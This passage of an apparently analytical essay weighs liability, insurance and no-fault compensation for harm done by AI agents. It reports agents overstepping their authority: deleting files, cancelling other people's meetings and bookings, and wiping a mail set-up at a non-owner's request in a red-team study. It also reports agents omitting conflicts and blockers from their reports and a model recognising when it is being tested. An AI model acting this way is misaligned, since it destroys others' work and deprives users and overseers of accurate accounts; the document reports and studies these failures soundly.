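Approval requests can also cost more than the accidents they prevent. Suppose, as before, that a tidying job goes wrong once in 10,000 times, and that reading a request properly takes ten seconds. With one request per job, someone would spend about 28 hours reading requests for each accident. That time is worth $1,667 and an accident costs $7,160, so the reading is worthwhile if it would catch at least 23 percent of accidents. With 20 requests per job, the reading would cost about $33,000 per accident, far more than the accident itself.

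The real figures would be worse, because few people would read the 9,000th request as carefully as the first.

Crane wants platforms to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the account's owner, before any destructive action. Railway prefers to delay destructive actions and make them reversible. For deletions, Railway's approach seems better, since it takes up nobody's time unless something has gone wrong. An email to a thousand customers can't be undone once it is sent, so asking first is worth the interruption. Notion's personal agent already asks its user before sending an email.

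### The burden on volunteers

A company can tell its IT department to review token permissions and agent settings, but a volunteer who maintains a free software library in the evenings has no such department and may not know the settings exist. It would be unfair to make that volunteer responsible for damage just because they control the repository, particularly when they earn nothing from it.

GitHub's rule on approvals shows the difficulty. A project with one active maintainer can't easily require a second person's approval, so the maintainer can either go without required approvals or use the new option of letting Copilot provide them. That option is therefore most tempting for projects with the fewest people to check how well Copilot reviews changes.

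Workspace controls also do little to prevent wasted time. They can stop a bad pull request from reaching the main branch, but a maintainer still has to read it. At 15 minutes each, 20 bad requests a week take five hours. Maintainers had even less control over the attack on Shambaugh, because the agent published it on its own blog. Some projects have responded by banning agents, but someone still has to spend time enforcing the ban.

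There are good reasons to put more of the duty on platforms than on small workspace owners. GitHub can set safe defaults once for millions of repositories, and it can limit how many pull requests a new account may open. It also earns money from Copilot, so it has a reason to make agents easy to use and may be slow to restrict them.

### What the owner of Ana's folder could have done

Giving Ana's agent its own account would not have prevented her accident, because the account would have needed editing rights in the project folder, where the drafts were. A separate account would have protected only her other seven folders.

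A recoverable bin would have prevented most of the loss. If each colleague had spent 15 minutes finding and restoring their drafts, the cost would have been $45 instead of $2,160. Permission to comment but not edit, which Notion offers for Custom Agents, would also have worked. The agent could have listed suspected duplicates for people to delete, although Ana would have saved less time.

If the storage company offered no way to recover deleted files, it should bear much of the colleagues' loss, because recovery is inexpensive to provide and obviously needed. If it offered recovery and Ana's employer turned it off, the employer should bear that share instead. If a volunteer set up the folder on a free service and left the default settings alone, the platform that chose those defaults is more responsible than the volunteer.

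The client's $5,000 loss is easier to assign under this view than under either of the previous ones. If the folder belongs to Ana's employer, the employer probably promised the work, knew when it was due and could have kept a backup. A storage company doesn't know its customers' deadlines, and its terms almost certainly exclude such losses.

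## The view that repair and insurance should come before blame

Ana's colleagues might wait a year to learn whether Ana, the maker of her agent or the storage company owes them anything, and they need their drafts in the meantime. Some people would therefore start with repair. They would restore what they can, give the affected people someone to complain to, and pay for the remaining losses from insurance or a common fund, without first proving that anyone was careless.

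Repair would sometimes take little effort. Andrew's agent could not put the stranger back in first place on the gym's waiting list, but a member of the gym's staff presumably could have done so in a minute or two, without anyone first deciding whether Andrew, OpenClaw, Anthropic or the booking company was at fault. A lawsuit over fault would cost far more than the place was worth, and winning it would not get the stranger into the class.

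There may also be nobody at fault. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) sorts policies on harm by agents into "sticks" (liability), "carrots" (immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose their practices) and "nets" (compensation without fault). In one of its examples, Operator, an early OpenAI agent, spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built in safeguards against such purchases. Haykel concludes that agents can cause harm even when nobody was grossly negligent. If the law compensates only victims of carelessness, some people who are harmed will get nothing.

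### What developers publish about repair

Developers and researchers describe how agents act in much more detail than how anyone would put a mistake right. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents, dating from 2020 onwards, that show this gap. Of these, 46 are research papers, and most of the others are technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. To be included, a document had to describe a system that did more than answer a single prompt and explain at least one mechanism connecting it to other software.

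The main coder then recorded how clearly each document described various functions, using a fairly strict standard. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, because a retry doesn't repair what the first attempt damaged. A feedback form did not count as a clear way to challenge an action unless the document also explained how someone would review the complaint.

| What the document describes | Clearly | Partly | Unclear | Visibly missing |
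|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| The limits of the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| When the agent hands over to a person | 7 | 43 | 10 | 3 |
| A pause before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
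| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(Three rows add up to 62 because the function did not apply to one document.)

Choosing documents for their technical detail probably favours records of actions over complaints procedures. The audit would miss any remedy that a company offers but does not describe in such documents.

Relying on one main coder affects the "partly" column most. A second coder who judged half of the 38 partial descriptions of recovery to be clear would have found 21 clear cases instead of two. But a more generous coder would also have found more clear cases in the other categories. If every partial description counted as clear, the gap would shrink a good deal but remain, with 60 documents describing records, 40 describing recovery and 29 describing a way to challenge an action.

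### Following one change through a repository

Shi and DiFranzo also propose following a single action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. A trace is a record of the action, and contestation means challenging it. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a shared repository, and the agent also upgrades a software library that a colleague's code relies on.

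The first problem is that the request did not make clear whether the agent was allowed to change libraries. It is usually easy to establish what the agent did, since the repository's history contains every altered line. People usually check the work at the pull request, which is too late if the agent has already altered a shared branch or its tests have called an outside service.

For validation, the agent typically runs the repository's own tests. If none of them covers the colleague's code, they can all pass while that code breaks. A better check would be one the agent doesn't control, such as a protected set of tests or a reviewer who reads the change itself instead of the agent's summary. Recovery is fairly easy here, because a maintainer can reverse the merge.

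Contestation is the least developed stage. The colleague can comment on the pull request, but a business that installed the broken release may not know that the pull request exists, and nobody has promised it an answer. Shi and DiFranzo want affected people to be able to identify the action that harmed them, find out who reviews complaints about it, and ask for a correction without needing the user's prompt or the full log. The organisation would keep the evidence only long enough for people to notice the harm, since logs can contain other people's private data. A company with a support desk could do this, but a volunteer project could probably manage only a contact address and a promise to read complaints, not a formal hearing with deadlines.

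### What version history can and can't undo

In Git, the system behind most code repositories, reverting a commit adds another that makes the opposite change. If an agent deleted 200 lines, the revert restores them and leaves later work alone, unless someone has since edited the same part of the file.

Git's history contains only what somebody committed to it. If a colleague works all morning without committing anything and the agent deletes the file at noon, Git can't recover that work. A leaked password causes the opposite problem, because deleting it from the latest version leaves it in the earlier ones. A revert also can't recall a release that other people have already installed. Shi and DiFranzo sensibly conclude from such cases that the harder an action is to repair, the more checking it needs beforehand.

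A project's saved history can't help restore files if the agent deletes the history too. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes an unverified account from September of a developer who told a Claude Code agent to change only a test copy of a project. A Windows "directory junction", which makes one folder appear inside another, apparently led the agent to treat the original files as part of the copy. It reportedly deleted about 48,000 of them in 103 seconds, along with the local Git history, which Git normally keeps in a hidden folder inside the project.

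William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, was luckier in November. He asked Claude to renumber the pages of old lecture notes and went to lunch. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law, then admitted to "carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Baude recovered the files from Dropbox, which had kept a separate version history that, as Cross points out, Claude could not access. An agent that was also signed in to his Dropbox account might have been able to delete that history.

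Baude lost only his own files, so nobody else had a claim against him. The same mistake in a shared folder would have harmed his colleagues, but the same history would have restored their files. He also got his files back without anyone having to establish whether Claude misread the instruction, had a software bug or had more access than Baude intended, which is still unclear.

### What insurance pays for now

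When nobody can restore what an affected person lost, insurance can sometimes compensate them, but much of the relevant cover is liability insurance, which generally pays only if the policyholder legally owes someone money. It helps if Ana is liable and can't afford to pay. If her colleagues' negligence claim fails because a deleted file doesn't count as damaged property, neither Ana nor her insurer owes them anything. To get paid without proving fault, the colleagues would need first-party insurance, which people or businesses buy to cover their own losses.

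Individuals probably have the least cover. American home insurance usually covers some liability for accidental injuries and damage to other people's physical property, but not for business activities. It might pay if Ana's dog knocked a visitor's laptop off the table, but it probably wouldn't if her agent deleted the files on it.

Businesses usually have general liability insurance, which covers injury, property damage and some harm to reputation, including defamation. The standard American wording does not treat electronic data as tangible property, so it was unlikely to cover deleted drafts even before insurers became concerned about AI.

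In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes that standard wording, introduced an exclusion for generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three versions. One removes cover for injury, property damage and reputational harm arising from generative AI, and another removes only the cover for reputational harm. If a small company's agent published an attack like the one on Shambaugh, either could leave the victim suing a company with no insurance and little money.

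Insurers can choose whether to add the exclusions, and as of July it was unclear how many had. The exclusions could spread widely, because ISO's wording underlies roughly 82 percent of US property and casualty policies, according to an estimate in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The insurer Berkley has written a much broader "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover professional errors and the decisions of company directors.

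Cyber insurance sounds more promising, and it often covers the policyholder's own lost business and the cost of restoring systems. But most cyber policies assume a specific security event, such as a server attack or an employee stealing data, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Ana gave her agent access deliberately, and it used only rights she held, so an insurer could argue that no such event occurred. The gym case might fit a cyber policy better, because that agent cancelled a booking it had no right to cancel.

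Many insurance policies don't make clear whether they cover losses caused by AI. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, read insurers' regulatory filings and found that most of the market had not taken a position on AI losses (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings*). A policyholder may therefore not find out whether it is covered until it makes a claim. CyberCube, an analytics firm, drew a grid of six kinds of AI event against 11 types of policy, but left all 66 squares blank because the answers vary between insurers (Hinton, 2026, *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*).

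Some companies have bought AI-specific insurance. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, has a policy that covers its agents' unauthorised actions, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. A separate company checked the agents' safety and issued a certificate to support the policy. Insurers who insist on such checks could prevent some accidents as well as pay for them. But most companies have not bought AI-specific policies, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence on AI risk to insurers (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

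Insurance, like litigation, is poorly suited to small losses, so even a policy that clearly covered agents might not compensate Ana's colleagues. Business policies usually have a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder has to pay. If the deductible were $5,000, the insurer would pay nothing towards $2,160 of lost work.

### How a no-fault fund would work

A no-fault fund could pay for some of what insurance leaves out. New Zealand has had a public scheme for accidental injuries since 1974. Injured people don't have to prove that anyone was careless, but in return they generally can't sue for compensation. The United States puts a small tax on each vaccine dose to fund payments for certain vaccine injuries. Both schemes deal with bodily injury, which a doctor can examine. A fund for harm caused by AI agents would have to verify claims of lost files and wasted hours, which are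 easier to exaggerate.

A claimant might have to show that an agent had destroyed or altered their work, that they had tried to restore it, and how long the repair took. The fund would pay a standard hourly rate up to a fixed limit, ideally within a few weeks, and a reviewer would hear disputes. In exchange, the fund would take over the claimant's right to sue.

This could make some lawsuits worth bringing. A colleague who lost $720 has little reason to go to court. But if the same flaw caused 100 accidents like Ana's every week, the fund would be paying people like her colleagues $216,000 a week, and it would have the evidence and the motive to sue the maker. However, the fund would inherit only the rights its claimants had, so if the law doesn't treat deleted files as damaged property, it could lose too, unless legislators gave it a separate right to recover the money.

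Suppose the limit is $1,000 for each claimant. After an accident like Ana's, the fund would pay $720 to each of the three colleagues and $1,000 to the client, a total of $3,160. If one tidying job in 10,000 goes wrong, payouts average about 32 cents a job, or 38 cents with a fifth added for administration. A user who ran 20 jobs a month would pay about $7.60 a month. If one job in a million goes wrong, the same user would pay less than eight cents a month.

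The fund would still be an inefficient way to cover the smallest losses. If a thousand people each lost $10 worth of time and reviewing a claim cost $50, the fund would spend $50,000 on reviews to pay out $10,000. A single payment to the project they all work on would make more sense, though it wouldn't compensate anyone for their exact loss.

### Care, prices and contributions

People may take less care if a fund pays for their accidents. This is less of a concern for Ana, because she would have little financial reason to read a list of files before each job even if she paid for every accident herself. At one accident in 10,000 jobs, she would be spending $10 worth of time to avoid an average loss of 72 cents. The risk is much higher if the folder is full of live drafts, and if she knows this and ignores it, the fund could reasonably charge her part of the cost.

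The maker's incentives matter more, because the maker could prevent most of these losses with a recoverable bin that costs one cent a job. If the fund charged every maker 38 cents a job, no maker would save anything by building one. If it charged each maker based on the claims its agents had caused, a maker could spend one cent on the bin and avoid nearly all of the 38 cents. The fund would then have to work out whose agent caused each loss. That would bring back some of the argument about blame, but affected people would not have to wait for it to finish.

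The fund would also have to decide whether an agent was involved. The editors of *The Challenge Sverige* could claim from a fund for harm by agents only if *Aftonbladet* was right about the cause and TV4 was wrong. That would be awkward to explain to someone who has lost hundreds of days of work. Covering human mistakes too would remove the distinction but cost a lot more.

Nobody yet has the data to price this coverage well. Li, writing as an actuary (someone who calculates insurance risks) in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, points out that agents leave thin records and can behave differently from one attempt to the next. The two accident rates above differ by a factor of 100, so an insurer that assumed the higher rate when the lower one was true would charge 100 times too much, while the opposite mistake could bankrupt it. One of the better arguments for trying a small fund is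 that it could start with low payout limits and adjust its charges every year.

One faulty update could still empty the fund. It would normally pay out $316,000 a week for 100 accidents. An update that caused 10,000 accidents at once would cost $31.6 million, nearly two years of normal payments. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns of such correlated losses because so many agents depend on a few companies' models. It argues that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates. A new fund would need either that kind of backing or a rule that reduces everyone's payment when too many claims arrive together.

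Commercial makers and platforms are the obvious contributors, since they earn money from agents and can add the charge to a subscription. But someone who runs a free agent program with a free model on their own computer pays no subscription, so paying customers would also be covering harm caused by the agents of people who contribute nothing. British drivers already have a similar arrangement, in which their insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau to compensate victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. Victims generally still have to show that the driver was at fault, but they can be paid even if the driver is never found. A similar body could help people harmed by an anonymous user's agent, as Shambaugh was.

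Compulsory insurance is another way to raise the money. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends it for certain uses of AI, together with strict liability for some harms. That seems reasonable for a company whose agents manage thousands of people's bookings. But requiring everyone who lets an agent tidy a folder to buy insurance would be very hard to enforce, and the paperwork could easily cost more than the accidents.

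### What Ana's colleagues would get

If the storage company had kept a copy of the drafts where the agent couldn't delete it, Ana's colleagues and the client would have almost nothing to claim.

If no copy survived and the colleagues were volunteers, each could ask the fund for $720. Suppose the form takes half an hour, worth $30, and the fund accepts nine valid claims in ten. Each colleague could then expect to gain $618, compared with nothing from a lawsuit. If they were salaried, their employer would make the claim and get $1,000 of its $2,160. Even that payment is debatable, since a business can keep its own backups and absorb a loss of this size.

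The client would get $1,000 of its $5,000 loss. Covering the full amount would raise the average payout from 32 cents a job to 72 cents, mostly to protect businesses that could have asked for protection in a contract. A low limit therefore seems right, even though a client without such a contract would bear most of its loss.

The fund could then take its time deciding whether to pursue Ana, the maker of her agent or the storage company, because her colleagues would already have their money.

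## Could the user have foreseen and prevented it?

A no-fault fund could pay Ana's colleagues regardless of what she should have known, but a court deciding a negligence claim would have to consider it, because the law rarely blames people for harm they couldn't foresee or prevent. Those who would hold the user liable argue that Ana knew agents make mistakes and still let hers delete files. Others would hold the maker liable, since Ana never chose to delete those drafts and couldn't inspect the software that deleted them.

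Both descriptions of Ana are accurate. The disagreement is about whether she had to foresee only that an agent might delete something it shouldn't, or that this agent would delete these drafts.

### Whether anyone can predict an agent

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues that users can't foresee what their agents will do. The argument builds on the "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm by machines whose behaviour their manufacturers can't predict or control. Krook argues that users are in the same position as those manufacturers, even though users write the agents' instructions. An agent may depart from its instructions because of a flaw in its training, a simple error, or text that an outsider has planted for it to read. The law can't hold the software responsible, so there may be no one to hold responsible for the harm.

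This argument excuses the maker as much as the user, so it doesn't help decide between them. It works better as a reason for strict liability or a common fund, neither of which depends on foresight. Krook also recommends strict liability for users where the risk is common knowledge, and for developers where the harm is to the public or to whole systems. Users who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards would commit an offence based on intent.

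Krook writes about criminal law, where serious offences usually require proof of what the defendant intended or knew. In negligence cases, courts ask only what a reasonable person would have anticipated, and their answer can depend on how broadly they describe the harm.

Two cases about burns, one Scottish and one English, show how much foreseeability depends on how the accident is described. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned one of two boys playing there. Nobody would have expected an explosion, but anyone could have expected a lamp to burn a child, so the House of Lords held the Post Office liable. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but the cover reacted chemically and the liquid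 erupted a minute or two later, burning a man nearby. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, so the employer was not liable.

Ana's case looks more like the manhole, because deleting the wrong file is a common mistake when tidying, whoever does it. The gym case is harder, because the answer depends on how specifically the harm is described. "The agent might do something unfair to get me a place" sounds foreseeable, but "the agent might find a missing check in the booking system and remove a stranger from the waiting list" would have sounded far-fetched to most customers at the time.

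### What publicity changes

This kind of accident sounds less far-fetched now that the gym case has been in the news. ASD, Australia's cybersecurity agency, had already warned in its guidance on agents that an agent may achieve its goal through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user wanted, and it presented the gym case as an example. ASD also listed vague instructions and poorly enforced limits among the things that make this more likely. A user who has the same accident in December 2026 will find it harder to say that nobody could have known.

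Reading about other people's agents gives a user only some warning about their own. Under a traditional American rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable for a bite if they had reason to know that this particular dog was dangerous, and news reports about other dogs don't count. Two agents that run on the same model are probably more alike than two dogs, so news about one should be some evidence that the other's user could have foreseen the harm. But it shouldn't be conclusive, because the agents may use different software and have different access.

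A foreseeable risk can also be too small to require precautions. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman on the road outside a ground. The club knew that balls occasionally left the ground, but this had happened only about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords found that the club had not been negligent. Users can learn from publicity that agents sometimes delete the wrong thing, but not how often, which they would need to know to decide how much care is reasonable.

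Makers usually know more about these failures than the public does. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a system for disclosing such behaviour, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying things its models had done in the previous six months. OpenAI couldn't easily claim to be unaware of a problem it had written up, but few people who ask an agent to tidy a folder will have read the reports. It would also be odd to make users liable just because makers' products had failed often enough for the failures to become well known.

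### An agent that asked the wrong person

Users also have to consider who else might give their agent instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to make them fail. The agents used OpenClaw with either Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. Each ran on its own isolated virtual machine and had email, persistent memory and access to Discord, a chat service. They could run any command on their machines, and some had full administrator rights.

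An agent's "owner" was the person who had set it up and could change its permissions. Everyone else who dealt with it was a "non-owner", including members of the same laboratory. Non-owners could talk to the agents freely but had no authority over them.

In one case a non-owner, Natalie, sent an invented password to an agent called Ash and asked it to keep the password secret from its owner, Chris. She later asked Ash to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually suggested resetting the whole account, which it called the "nuclear" option. It asked Natalie to confirm, and after she did, it asked again before going ahead.

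Ash wiped the mail set-up on its own machine and lost access to its email. It reported that the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the email on the provider's website. Chris then had to reinstall the mail software, which had taken a long time to set up. The paper's later discussion says Ash deleted the owner's "entire mail server", which overstates the damage.

Ash asked for confirmation before doing something drastic, as many people think agents should, but it asked Natalie, who wanted the email gone and wouldn't have to repair anything. If Chris had known about the plan, one message would probably have stopped it.

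Other people's information was at risk too. Ash gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person, and then the full text of nine. Another agent disclosed its owner's Social Security number, bank account and medical details, all invented for the test. But agents refused requests to forge a sender's address and to alter stored emails.

These results can't show how often agents fail. The researchers were trying to cause failures, the owners had deliberately given the agents very broad access, and the agents ran on an early version of OpenClaw with many bugs. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that such failures can happen, which takes only one example.

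They name five candidates for blame in Ash's case: the non-owner who made the request, the agent, the owner who hadn't restricted access, the developers of the agent software, and the company that trained the model. They don't choose among them, and note that the answer might differ between psychology, philosophy and law. At a minimum, they want those who build and deploy agents to explain what human oversight there is, what it can realistically achieve, and which failures remain. They doubt that anyone can be properly accountable while agents can't reliably verify who is talking to them.

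Outside an experiment, Natalie would arguably deserve much of the blame, because she twice approved the destruction of a mail set-up that she knew wasn't hers. The owner's share would depend on whether the software offered a simple way to limit who could give orders. Anyone who has read the study and still gives an agent full control of a machine, then connects it to a public channel without such a limit, can hardly call the result unforeseeable.

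### How often agents go beyond the request

Researchers have also tested ordinary requests, with nobody trying to trick the agent. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 simulated office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the request authorised, and a program checked every change the model made against that list. Each model attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs.

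The models achieved the user's goal in 89.2 percent of runs but made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2 percent. About half of those runs affected someone outside the workspace. The rate depended heavily on the kind of request.

| Type of task | Example of a request | Unauthorised change | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, when there are two | Forwarding one without asking | 38.8% |
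| Easy to confuse | Reply to the latest request, when a similar email exists | Replying to the wrong email | 7.8% |
| Knock-on effects | Move a meeting that includes outside partners | Sending the partners new invitations | 6.5% |
| Tempting extras | Reply to a customer about an outage | Also commenting on an internal ticket | 11.0% |

For the three types of clear request together, the rate was 8.4 percent. The models were instructed to ask a short question if a request was ambiguous, but they still went ahead in almost two-fifths of the ambiguous cases. Connected items, such as email threads and recurring meetings, are common in shared work, and the models went ahead with 76.1 percent of the ambiguous requests that involved them, compared with 10.6 percent of those that involved a standalone item.

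Some of these boundaries are debatable. If Ana asks an agent to move a meeting, she may well want it to tell everyone who is coming about the change. The researchers describe their boundaries as a default that others can inspect, not the correct answer for every user. They also didn't measure whether anyone would have been harmed.

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a direct conflict between two people. In each of 268 cases, an existing task was already using something the agent needed for a new task, such as disk space, a file or a meeting room. The agent could stop the existing task but didn't have permission to. The researchers wanted it to find a way round the conflict or, if there wasn't one, to explain the problem and let the user decide.

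The tests covered 17 models in three different harnesses. In 44.5 percent of runs, the agent completed its own task and the existing one failed. This rate ranged from 25.2 percent for the best combination of model and harness to 61.2 percent for the worst. The average was lower, at 26.9 percent, for the 20 cases about everyday matters such as calendars and reservations. In one of these, an agent that needed a room for a client meeting cancelled another team's recurring meeting to get it, then reported only that it had booked the room and sent the invitations.

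The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7 percent of runs, according to a second model that reviewed the records of each run. They deliberately interfered in 68.5 percent of the runs where they had recognised the conflict, compared with 36.1 percent of the others. The researchers checked 50 of the second model's judgements about interference by hand and agreed with 98 percent of them.

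These figures come from a stress test in which every case contained a conflict, and Xie and colleagues warn against reading them as real accident rates. The same caution applies to the office tasks, but the rates are high enough to matter even if such situations are rare. Suppose one tidying job in 100 contains an ambiguity like those in the test, and the agent guesses without asking in 38.8 percent of them. It would make an unauthorised change in about one job in 258. If each mistake did as much harm as Ana's accident, reading a list of files first would be worthwhile, because one in 258 is above the threshold of one in 716, but most mistakes would do much less harm.

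### Whether newer models are safer

Both sets of tests used models that their makers have since replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an internal test of difficult business situations in which a model might expose confidential information, share a dashboard too widely or delete data. The GPT-6 Astra model produced unintended outcomes 89 percent less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and 74.7 percent less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, but if GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in 20 percent of the tests, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 would have failed in about 9 percent and GPT-6 Astra in about 2 percent.

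In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that its two newest models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. On most of OpenAI's alignment tests, they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, make these omissions much less common.

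Those omissions make harm harder for users to prevent. When an agent reports that it has finished but leaves out what went wrong, its user has no reason to look for damage while it is still easy to repair. Xie and colleagues found a similar problem when they checked runs in which the agent had deliberately disrupted an existing task and finished its own. In 31.9 percent of those runs, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it.

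OpenAI's results probably reflect a real improvement, but the company designed the tests and sells the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also highlights OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would be less safe in Ana's folder than in the tests.

OpenAI's marketing could also affect what users ought to foresee. The company called GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but it tells users in its terms to supervise what its agents do. A user who relied on the marketing would have a fair complaint, although a court would probably give more weight to the terms.

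### What a warning to the agent would have changed

People who blame the user often say she should have given better instructions. Xie and colleagues tested one such instruction, a sentence telling the agent that it was in a shared environment and should avoid affecting existing work. Deliberate interference fell from 57.1 percent of runs to 49.9 percent. Telling agents instead that they could stop other processes if necessary raised interference by 7.7 percentage points.

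The warning therefore prevented only about one in eight cases of interference. If Ana's only mistake was leaving out a warning like that, these results suggest that the agent would probably have done the same thing anyway, which could defeat a claim against her on causation.

Choosing a safer agent would have helped more. In the office tasks, the rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both completed most of their tasks. But few users would know these figures, and knowing the model isn't enough to predict whether an agent will interfere. When Xie and colleagues ran the same model on the same case in two harnesses, it interfered in one but not the other in 17.9 percent of comparisons.

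Copying the folder, or giving the agent access to only part of it, protects other people's files whatever the agent does. There is therefore a much stronger case for blaming users for the access they gave the agent than for how they worded their instructions.

### What makers tell their models about other people

Krook points out that an agent follows its developer's instructions as well as its user's. Some developers publish rules for their models' conduct, and these rules are useful evidence of what the developers expected to go wrong.

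The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks whose instructions a model should follow: OpenAI's first, then the application developer's, then the user's. The model should treat text from anyone else, such as an email it reads, as information rather than instructions. It should also stay within the scope agreed with the user, keep side effects small (especially those that are hard to reverse), and tell the user about them.

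Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar ranking but gives more guidance on how to treat everyone else. Claude should consider the interests of people it isn't working for, and it shouldn't harm or deceive them on a user's behalf. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate to the other side without representing them. The constitution also says that stopping to ask a person is most likely to be worth the delay right before a destructive action.

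Microsoft published a draft code for its models in September 2026. According to THE Journal, an education technology magazine, the draft puts human control above finishing a task and would have a model fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used it in training and plans to guide development with a revised version from 2027.

An agent that followed any of these rules should not have removed a stranger from the gym's waiting list. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules also cover Ash's mistake, because neither would let a stranger's request override the owner's interests.

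The rules help users more than makers in a dispute about foresight. If Anthropic wants Claude to pause before destructive actions, Ana can say she reasonably expected it to pause, and her colleagues can say Anthropic had foreseen the danger. Anthropic can answer that the constitution describes goals and that its terms warn of errors. That is a fair answer to a claim that Anthropic broke a promise, but a weaker one to a claim that it should have added a safeguard.

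### Harmful, vague and exceeded instructions

How much Ana should have foreseen also depends on what she asked for. If she had told the agent to delete a colleague's drafts because she was angry with him, she would have intended the harm, and there would be little dispute that she could have foreseen it. The most important evidence would be the message itself and proof that she sent it. Ash's case shows why proof of the sender matters, and the dispute over MJ Rathbun shows how hard it is to establish what a user ordered without a full log. If the log showed that the agent had warned her or refused, and that she had got round the refusal, the maker would have a good defence. If the agent usually refused such requests but complied this time without comment, the maker might share some of the blame.

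Ana's actual instruction, to tidy the folder, was vague. It would help to know her exact words, whether she knew about the drafts, and whether the agent had made a similar mistake for her before. It would also help to know whether the agent could see signs that the files were in use, such as an edit from that morning, and whether it asked her about them.

Experts could then give the same instruction to the same version of the agent in 100 copies of the folder. If it deleted the drafts in 40 of them, the maker should have found the problem before releasing the agent. If it deleted them in none, the mistake was probably rare, but the test couldn't show how rare. An agent that made the mistake once in 10,000 jobs would complete all 100 trials without it 99 percent of the time.

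If Ana had instead given the agent a list of 12 duplicates to delete and it had deleted a thirteenth file, she would have a much better defence. She would have used her own judgement to decide which files to delete, and the agent would have ignored her decision. The list, the log and the agent's permission settings would show most of what happened. She might still owe something if she had turned off a confirmation step, or if the agent had ignored a list before and she had kept using it without a backup.

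The maker's records would be the most useful evidence in that case. If other customers had already reported that the agent deleted files not on their lists, the maker knew about a fault that Ana had no way to discover. Her colleagues would probably need a court order to see those reports.

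## Whose consent is needed?

Ana's colleagues might have a complaint even if her agent had tidied the folder perfectly. They had agreed to let Ana edit their files, but nobody had asked them about an agent. Ana could answer that her permission to edit covers any tool she uses, just as it covers a spell checker. Her colleagues could reply that using an agent is more like giving a temp her password.

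### Three people who might have to agree

Ana, the agent's user, has to agree to lend it her access. The workspace owner has to allow agents in the folder. The agent may also change the files of co-users, the other people who work there.

Ana can't consent on behalf of the workspace's owner. If her employer bans agents from its servers, she breaks that rule by using one, even if she trusts it. She can't consent for her colleagues either, although they accepted many kinds of changes when they let her edit their files. For example, they probably wouldn't mind her agent correcting a date.

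The owner of a workspace can consent to more than its other users can. An employer usually owns what its staff write at work, so it can let an agent rewrite a report even if the report's author objects. Contributors to open-source projects license their code in advance for other people to modify. But an owner can't consent to everything on other people's behalf. If a gym lets agents make bookings, its customers haven't agreed to lose their places to those agents. In some jurisdictions, an employer also can't consent to a recording for everyone in a meeting.

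A co-user's agreement covers the least. One colleague can let Ana's agent edit his drafts, but he can't agree on behalf of the other two or overrule the employer.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, customers wanted an agent to shop for them on Amazon's website, and Amazon didn't want it there. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. When a customer asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions on where to go next, and the Assistant carries them out in the customer's browser.

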